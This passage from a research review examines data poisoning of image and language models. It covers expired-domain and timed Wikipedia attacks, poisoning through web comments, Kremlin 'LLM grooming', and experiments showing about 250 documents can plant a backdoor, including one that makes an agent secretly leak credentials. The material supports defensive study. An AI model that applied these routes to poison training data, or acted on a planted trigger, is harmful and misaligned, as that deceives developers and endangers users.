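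The attack transferred better than most of the classifier poisons. With 200 poisons, it succeeded 87–96% of the time when the attacker designed them on the victim's own model and 72–90% of the time when the attacker used a different model. Poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky", so a developer couldn't avoid the attack by rewording prompts. A model trained on 500 poisons still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean images.

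Attacking 250 concepts at once, with 100 poisons each, also damaged the model's output on unrelated prompts. But this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter of the number of clean pictures in a normal update.

### Detecting and removing the perturbation

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade to help artists fight companies that use their work without permission, and released it as a free program. According to the LightShed project page, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times in total.

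A free program also helps anyone who wants to undo its effects, because they can run it on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to train a network that reproduces only the perturbation in a picture. If the network finds one, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the perturbation. In tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the regular structure of the perturbations, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes.

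Nightshade can still protect artists when a company detects it. Shan and colleagues point out that a company that filters out Nightshade pictures is no longer training on them. LightShed undermines this protection because it lets a company clean the pictures and then train on them.

LightShed needs examples from the tool it is meant to defeat, so an attacker who keeps their method private is harder to catch. That advantage may not last, because *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes removing protective perturbations with ordinary image models such as FLUX, without before-and-after pairs.

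### Altered pixels and false pairings

An attacker who pairs images with false captions needs no surrogate model and no invisible change to the images. The captions are still false if the victim picks a different architecture or crops the pictures, so most of what made the classifier attacks fragile doesn't apply.

But false pairings are easier to spot. Developers commonly use a model like CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture, then drop the poor matches. Shan and colleagues tried such a filter, set so that it also discarded 10% of clean pairs. It caught 89% of the openly false pairs but only 47% of the Nightshade pictures, and Nightshade's success rate fell by less than four percentage points. Catching 89% would probably stop an attack that needs 1,000 false pairs, but it may not stop one that needs three, because an attacker could submit 30 and about three would get through.

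The expired-address attack gets around this filter in another way, because the attacker swaps the pictures after the dataset's builders have finished filtering. A developer would have to score the pairs again after downloading them.

LightShed has the opposite weakness. It checks only pixels, so it would miss an unaltered photo of a cat with a caption about dogs. A developer who wants to stop both kinds of poison needs to use both checks.

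Developers can also discard the web captions and have a model write new ones. This should remove most false pairings, because the new caption describes what the picture shows. But when Shan and colleagues tried it against Nightshade, the attack's success fell by less than six percentage points, because Nightshade's captions were already correct. Recaptioning also makes the captioning model a target. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that poisons the captioning model, which then writes false captions for the next model's training data.

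## Who can get poisoned text into a pretraining corpus?

Studies of image poisoning usually assume the attacker can edit a chosen share of a known dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* points out that a vast literature makes this assumption without explaining how the attacker got poison into the dataset.

To check whether their poisoning budget was plausible, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the class names. Their transfer task lets the attacker poison 10% of the pictures in a class, but only the search for "dog" had a single source that supplied that large a share of the results. The check is rough because it counts the pictures that established websites already have in the results rather than how many a newcomer could add.

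A text corpus draws on billions of pages from all kinds of sites and has no classes to fill. To poison it, an attacker has to get text onto pages that a developer will collect and keep.

### Changing what the dataset points to

Attackers can exploit expired web addresses because large image datasets often contain only links and captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, since storing them in the dataset would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems.

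According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed web addresses in 2023 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures. That is roughly 40,000 pictures, 40 times as many as the team replaced in its own attack on a CLIP-style model. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their links have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because its builders had spent nearly a year collecting them and some links had lapsed in that time.

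The team bought some of the lapsed domains to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They logged requests without serving any pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack. In one dataset of 3 million pictures, the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing adverts. They found no attack on LAION-400M either, but they inspected only a few thousand of its millions of domains.

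Buying lapsed domains is less useful for poisoning text datasets. Common Crawl, the main public source of web text, stores the pages themselves, so later changes to a page don't affect the stored copy. The attacker must have the poison in place when the crawler visits.

The paper's second attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. A bad edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before an article was copied. Using 18 months of edit records, the paper estimates that timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages studied, the estimates ranged from 1% to 25%.

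"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" made no edits to Wikipedia, and it acknowledges that bans and rate limits would stop anyone from vandalising 6.5% of the site's articles. It makes more sense to read that figure as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the copy of Wikipedia used for training.

In response, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents) for each picture. The team added an option to the most popular download program that rejects any picture whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million pictures collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Perhaps for this reason, three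 datasets published after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed holding each copy for a day and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that this would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. They notified Wikipedia of the problem but don't report that it changed its procedure.

### Comments on other people's pages

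Wikipedia is now a tiny part of most training corpora. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind *Olmo 3*, while pages from Common Crawl make up 97%. They asked whether an outsider could poison those pages by posting comments on them, much as spammers and propagandists already do. Their outsider doesn't know which pages a developer will use and has no access to the training process.

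They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They also replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract a page's text. The planted comment survived 71.9% of the time.

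The third stage removed the most. Simple rules on features such as length, repetition and blocked sites let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, these filters kept 5.5% of the pages.

The product is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. The table applies these rates to an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues found was enough to create a backdoor.

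| Stage | Share that gets through | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages the attacker tries | – | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| Page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 250 |

Nearly all of the 190,000 attempts fail on pages that have no comments, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need to post only about 6,500 comments.

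On the other hand, the 3.4% includes sites that require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without one. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and human moderators, which don't show up in a saved page, and it holds only if the crawler returns to the page after the comment appears. If moderators deleted nine out of ten comments, the attacker would need to post 65,000, which is still feasible with automated tools.

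Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is larger than all of Wikipedia. That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the archive that allows comments.

The wording of a comment hardly affected its chances of passing the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword comments over several rounds to get more of them through, survival did not improve significantly. This makes sense because the filters score a whole page, and one comment is a small part of it. A page with an absurd claim about gravity in its comments passed the quality filter comfortably. Quality filters stop the unreadable passages that Bouaziz and colleagues optimised, but they aren't designed to detect a fluent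 false claim in the comments below a decent article.

These findings come from simulations and one open set of filters. Graf and colleagues posted comments only to test sites on their own machines because poisoning real websites could have harmed people. Companies with private crawlers and filters may keep far more or far fewer of these pages.

### Why adverts don't work

Anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on other people's pages, but that text is unlikely to end up in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. A typical slot is an empty box that a script fills when somebody opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

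They then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run them. Most adverts loaded inside separate frames, whose contents browsers keep apart from the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. Advertising networks isolate adverts for other reasons, but the isolation also blocks this kind of poisoning.

### Rewriting, and checking where text came from

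Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated its own instructions word for word in 1%. Claims that one company or product is better than a rival survived in 65.3%. When poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so rewriting mostly broke the link between them that a backdoor depends on.

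The figure of 250 applies to backdoors. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker who needed the exact trigger to survive would have to post about 15 times as many comments, while someone who only wanted to spread an opinion would need about one and a half times as many. Rewriting therefore defends well against unusual strings but poorly against propaganda, which is written to survive paraphrase by human readers.

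Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could also remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls and check new text more carefully. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there would close much of this route. The paper doesn't test any of these measures against a determined attacker, and removing comments would discard a lot of genuine discussion.

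### Propaganda written for machines

Some people already try to influence language models through the web. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI rather than human readers, a practice the group called "LLM grooming".

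Leaked documents give more direct evidence of intent in another campaign. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots say about politics. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, Bloomberg found three sites with altered copies of Wikipedia articles about Armenia.

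It is less clear how much the company achieved. UNITED24 Media says that a German project had already produced about 200,000 pages, while InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, describes those pages as planned. The summary also says that the hosting company blocked the three Armenian sites. The files mention "training" six AI platforms every month, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so this may just mean feeding the platforms edited articles through search.

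### Training or search?

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during training, or it can find the claim on a web page that it looks up while answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for a company to train and release a new model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, not in their training data as Schneier's title suggests.

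The most-quoted figure about Pravda has caused the same confusion. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Many people took this as evidence of poisoned training data, but NewsGuard's description, as quoted by Meduza, refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda when there is no reliable coverage of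 a subject, which is called a data void.

That explains the citations well but reveals little about training, because a model can absorb a claim without citing anything. It also doesn't make the problem small for people who ask about obscure subjects. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two newer models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

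Data voids can't be the only explanation, though. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4% of Latvian ones, most often on well-documented topics. Only 1% of those citations were to Pravda. Most were to open Russian state media and institutions, which publish a lot in Russian on a wide range of topics. The rate didn't rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

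### What has reached the training data

The most direct look at training data comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are only 0.002% of even a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, but they are 160 times the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. Whether that is a lot depends on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this kind of poison.

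Pravda pages can also reach a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network as a source.

Being in Common Crawl doesn't mean being in a model. To test for that, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta without chat training, the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the real text. The model's data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab used older material:

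| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, a covert Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on websites run by Glassbridge, a group of pro-China PR firms | Empty pages, because scripts load the text | No |
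| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through Glassbridge | Readable | Almost word for word |

DFRLab found that the model had clearly memorised some state media text, but didn't test whether this changed its answers to ordinary questions. This finding is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data. A failure to recite a page also doesn't show that the page was missing from the training data, because a model can learn from text without memorising it. Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger site, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

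The two texts the model reproduced came from openly identified state broadcasters and did not need to be hidden. The Glassbridge articles failed for the same reason as the adverts. Whether a page gets into a corpus seems to depend a lot on how easy it is to crawl and how widely it is copied, which a propagandist may or may not have planned.

DFRLab recommends that developers check archives like Common Crawl for known propaganda sites and remove them before training. This costs little compared with retraining a model, and it should work against Pravda, whose sites researchers already track. It wouldn't catch the same text reprinted on other sites or posted in a comment on a respectable blog.

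## How many documents does a triggered behaviour need?

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, a group mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents to plant a backdoor.

### Gibberish on demand

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research found makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran each version three times.

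The backdoor makes a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. Each poisoned document starts with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals, for example, can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse.

Their measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

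perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. A model that picked evenly among 50 tokens at every step would produce text with a perplexity of 50. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the averages. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because at that level the text was visibly degraded.

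The threshold is a rough judgement, but changing it would make little difference. Models of every size ended more than 200 points higher with the trigger than without after training on 250 poisoned documents, while 100 documents did not produce a backdoor at any size. Because the measure is an average, it doesn't show what share of the 300 passages turned into gibberish.

Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that, by the end of training, 250 documents had raised perplexity by about 240 points in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, when perplexity climbed steeply. In the smallest model, the climb came later, after roughly 150 to 250. The figure of 250 is just one of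 the three the team tried, and the real minimum probably lies between 100 and 250 and may be a little lower for larger models.

### What the number means as a share

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the 0.1% poison rate that an earlier pretraining study used.

| | 600-million model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
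| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% rate | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

In the largest model's training data, there was one poisoned document for every billion tokens or so.

Model size and dataset size grow together in the main comparison, so clean data might dilute the poison while larger models make up for it by learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the data partly rule this out. At a fixed model size, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, and only the two smaller model sizes.

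The largest dataset here is also far smaller than those used to train today's leading models. The results show no sign that the pattern breaks down at larger scales, but applying it to those models is still an extrapolation.

Document length is another problem. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in saved web pages averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The estimate that 6,500 attempted comments could create a backdoor therefore assumes that a short comment is as effective as a long document, which the pretraining experiments didn't test. Souly and colleagues also put the poison straight into the training data, whereas a real quality filter would probably remove many pages that are mostly gibberish.

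### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, to check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish. This let them report an actual success rate, the share of triggered continuations that changed language. They used Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023 whose developers had published copies saved throughout its training, and resumed pretraining from the halfway point.

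The experiments varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many poisoned examples went into a batch (the examples used for one weight update) and how often poisoned batches occurred. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far, almost regardless of the rate. However, when poisoned examples made up a large share of a batch, the attack needed more of them in total to have the same effect.

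In another test, they gave the same poison to copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was matched, all three copies had learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches, so four times as much clean training beforehand made no difference. But four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. Filling whole batches with poison is inefficient, which probably explains part of the gap, though German may also be harder to teach than gibberish.

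Clean data mattered much more when it came after the poison. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. It started close to 100% in each case, but how fast it fell depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about why. In a run poisoned near the end of pretraining, the rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by a similar amount. The same training soon stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which makes a backdoor harder to find by accident.

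The finding that the number of documents needed stays constant therefore applies to poison spread throughout training. It doesn't imply that 250 documents have the same effect no matter when they appear.

### Fine-tuning

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training set mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request with the trigger received a compliant answer. Another language model judged whether each response complied. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent.

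To put a number on "hardly", they searched for a simple formula that fit the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where β is the poison count and n the size of the dataset. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data thus costs the attacker four more examples. Other formulas would fit the same points, as the paper acknowledges, so this one is a description of the range tested and a poor guide to datasets of trillions of tokens.

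GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from 2023, gave similar results when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A backdoor that switched its answers to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This number stays constant only if the rest of the training procedure is unchanged. With the 1,000-example dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the requirement from 90 poisoned examples to 20.

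The order of the training data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor, and 100,000 of them brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 or more worked well, unless the learning rate had already dropped towards zero. The team was puzzled that 20 poisoned examples could leave a backdoor when they came before the clean data but not when they came after it. It suspects that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn.

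In the Llama experiment, the number of refused harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned ones, so the hundredfold increase consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute this backdoor, but not what thousands of extra refusals would do.

Training directly against the planted behaviour weakened it quickly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. But a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples that counter it so precisely.

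### The constant depends on the behaviour

Two other groups have found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, though the numbers they found were very different. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, paired harmful requests that ended in a trigger word with the single-word answer "Sure", and included no harmful answers. In Llama models of 1 and 8 billion weights, the trigger led to harmful answers up to about 80% of the time. The effect levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure", but usually wrote nothing more.

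Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more poisoned examples in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, as an agent that secretly leaks the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90% of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly reached it from about 1,000.

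Near that boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Despite the number of runs, the evidence on dilution is limited, because the number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, again a factor of four.

Clean data also helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models had a misfire rate that low. An attacker who supplies too much poison therefore risks producing a model that misfires often enough for a developer to notice.

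In pretraining too, triggering an agent's actions seems to take more poison than triggering gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used about 100 million tokens for its most reliable attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects to broad readings of the 250-document figure mainly because Souly and colleagues planted a very simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. Their result therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic had already listed more complex behaviours and larger models as open questions. The objection is fair, but it concerns how many documents are needed and gives no reason to think that clean data would start to dilute the poison.

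### Why the number might stay constant

The simplest explanation is that hardly any clean page contains a rare trigger, so training on a billion more clean pages barely changes what the model learns to write after it. In *Nightshade*, by contrast, clean pictures did contradict the poison, and the attack needed more poisoned pictures as the number of clean ones grew. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They could have done so by adding clean documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger, then measuring how many more poisoned documents the attack needed.

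Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen3-8B model to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers, much as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Every request in the resulting 5,000 examples mentioned the same user name. A student model trained on these examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. After training on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 clean lists without the name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 examples alone for the same number of steps as the mixed data had no effect.

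Their explanation is that the poison on its own is ambiguous. The model could link German either to the number task or to the name, and it takes the easier link, which is the task. Clean lists rule that link out, because they contain the task but no trace of German. A simple regression model gives the fraction of the trait that the student shows when it meets the name in ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + s·n)).

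Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and s how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a describes how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c, which is much larger, describes how strongly it resists linking the trait to the name. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.76.

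With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the poison count. This is what we would expect if a triggered behaviour needed a constant number of poisoned documents. In pretraining, ordinary web documents may have the same role as the clean lists, since they resemble the openings of the poisoned documents but lack the trigger and the gibberish.

The experiments support parts of this account. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the student produced no German, and with 100,000 clean lists it needed about 500 poisoned examples before it learned anything. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where clean digits of the right kind raised a backdoor's success on unfamiliar digits from 10% to 61%. But the formula leaves out an important effect of sparsity. Once an average batch held less than one poisoned example,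 adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Yet the backdoor still worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, where the poison was far sparser. Perhaps a document that openly shows the behaviour affects the model more strongly than a list of numbers that reflects it only indirectly, but neither study compared the two.

Another possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data they train on. The evidence suggests this is at most a minor factor, because the count also stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues varied only the amount of clean data, over a fourfold range in pretraining and a hundredfold range in fine-tuning. Larger models' faster learning could still matter over wider ranges, and the earlier onset in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models hints that it does.

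Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. A batch with 500 poisoned examples still produces only one update, which would explain why poison was less efficient when packed densely into batches. The learning-rate results also fit, since a model should need fewer updates if each one is larger. They saw this loss of efficiency only at densities far above any that a web author could arrange.

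If the number of separate poisoned updates matters, one of Anthropic's reassurances is weaker. Anthropic argues that its 250-document finding is of little use to attackers, because their real difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee one page could always make it longer. But one very long page would produce fewer separate updates than 250 scattered ones, unless the developer's software split it and spread the pieces through training.

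### A theory of general damage

All these studies ask whether the trigger works. Poison might also make a model slightly worse at everything else, and there the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study only this general damage. They compare a poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and define

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

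The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, trained on data poisoned with triggered gibberish or switches into French. The damage was roughly Cρᵃ, where ρ is the share of poisoned tokens and C is a coefficient. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

A fractional exponent is unexpected if the loss changes smoothly as poison enters the data. In that case, a small share ρ of poison moves the best weights by an amount proportional to ρ. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so the damage grows with the square of the distance moved. That makes a equal to 2, and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number exponents are possible under such smooth conditions, so those conditions must not hold in the language models.

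They then build a case they can solve exactly, a linear regression in which each example carries information about just one weight. Examples vary greatly in size. The chance that one exceeds size t is t^(−q), so a low q means that rare, very large examples carry much of the signal. Poisoned examples have shifted labels, and the learner limits the damage by capping every example's influence at τ. A higher cap preserves more of the signal from rare examples but lets each poisoned example distort the fit more, and the best cap balances these two effects. The result depends on how much data there is for each weight. The table omits constant factors.

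| | A few examples per weight | Very many examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at cap τ | τ^(−q) + ρτ² | (τ^(−(q−1)) + ρτ)² |
| Best cap | ρ^(−1/(q+2)) | ρ^(−1/q) |
| Damage at the best cap | ρ^(q/(q+2)) | ρ^(2−2/q) |
| Exponent when q = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

When data is scarce, most weights receive no poison, but those that do have too few clean examples to offset it, so the poison rate determines how many weights have large errors. When data is plentiful, every weight receives a little poison and a lot of clean data, so the errors average out. For q = 2, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the scarce case and to a hundredth in the plentiful one. The scarce case is more fragile whenever q is above about 1.24.

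The argument is less rigorous when extended from this regression to language models. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cap, because the model hasn't yet fitted the directions in which the loss changes most slowly. If the error on clean data shrinks with training time T as T^(−β) while the poison's influence grows as T^γ, the exponent becomes 2β/(β + γ) where the two effects balance. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in one model with 168 million weights. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions that they leave for later work to check.

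The theory doesn't conflict with a constant number of poisoned documents being enough, because it doesn't model triggered behaviour. The poisoned documents for the gibberish backdoor made up so little of the training data that the models still wrote normally without the trigger. Still, poison in the regression does most harm where clean examples are scarce, which suggests a parallel with rare triggers, since very few clean examples contain them.

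### Why the image results can stand

The gibberish documents openly show the trigger followed by the behaviour, so ordinary next-token training is enough for a model to learn the connection. The classifier poisons had to work through tiny pixel changes, and the triggerless ones also had no rare trigger to rely on. The failures of these classifier poisons are compatible with openly written backdoors needing only a small, constant number of documents.

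The two kinds of attack differ in both disguise and trigger, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Comparing two of the earlier text attacks helps a little, because both hid their poison but only one had something like a trigger. Bouaziz and colleagues tied their poison to a secret prompt, and found that disguising it weakened the attack but adding clean data barely did. Draganov and colleagues used no trigger in their main experiments, where adding clean data diluted the poison.

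These studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a trigger protects poison from dilution, while disguise mostly weakens each poisoned example. If so, an openly written claim with no trigger should behave differently from the gibberish backdoor, and it seems to. In the smallest model that Graf and colleagues pretrained, with 65 million weights, the preference for a promoted company or product rose by 3 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. There was no sudden jump like the one seen with the triggered gibberish.

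## Can poisoning change ordinary answers, with no trigger?

The smuggler's attack has a close counterpart in language models, where a user asks an ordinary question with no trigger and gets the attacker's answer. The attacker can state that answer openly in web text, but the training corpus already contains many answers to most questions worth tampering with.

A simple count shows why that should matter. Suppose a question comes up in the corpus with the true answer c times and with the false answer p times. If q is the probability that the model gives the false answer, next-token training lowers

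−c · log(1 − q) − p · log q,

which is smallest at q = p/(p + c). With 250 false pages against 9,750 true ones, q is 2.5%, and ten times as many true pages would reduce it to about 0.26%. If the 250 pages instead follow a trigger that no clean page contains, c is zero and q is 100% however large the corpus is.

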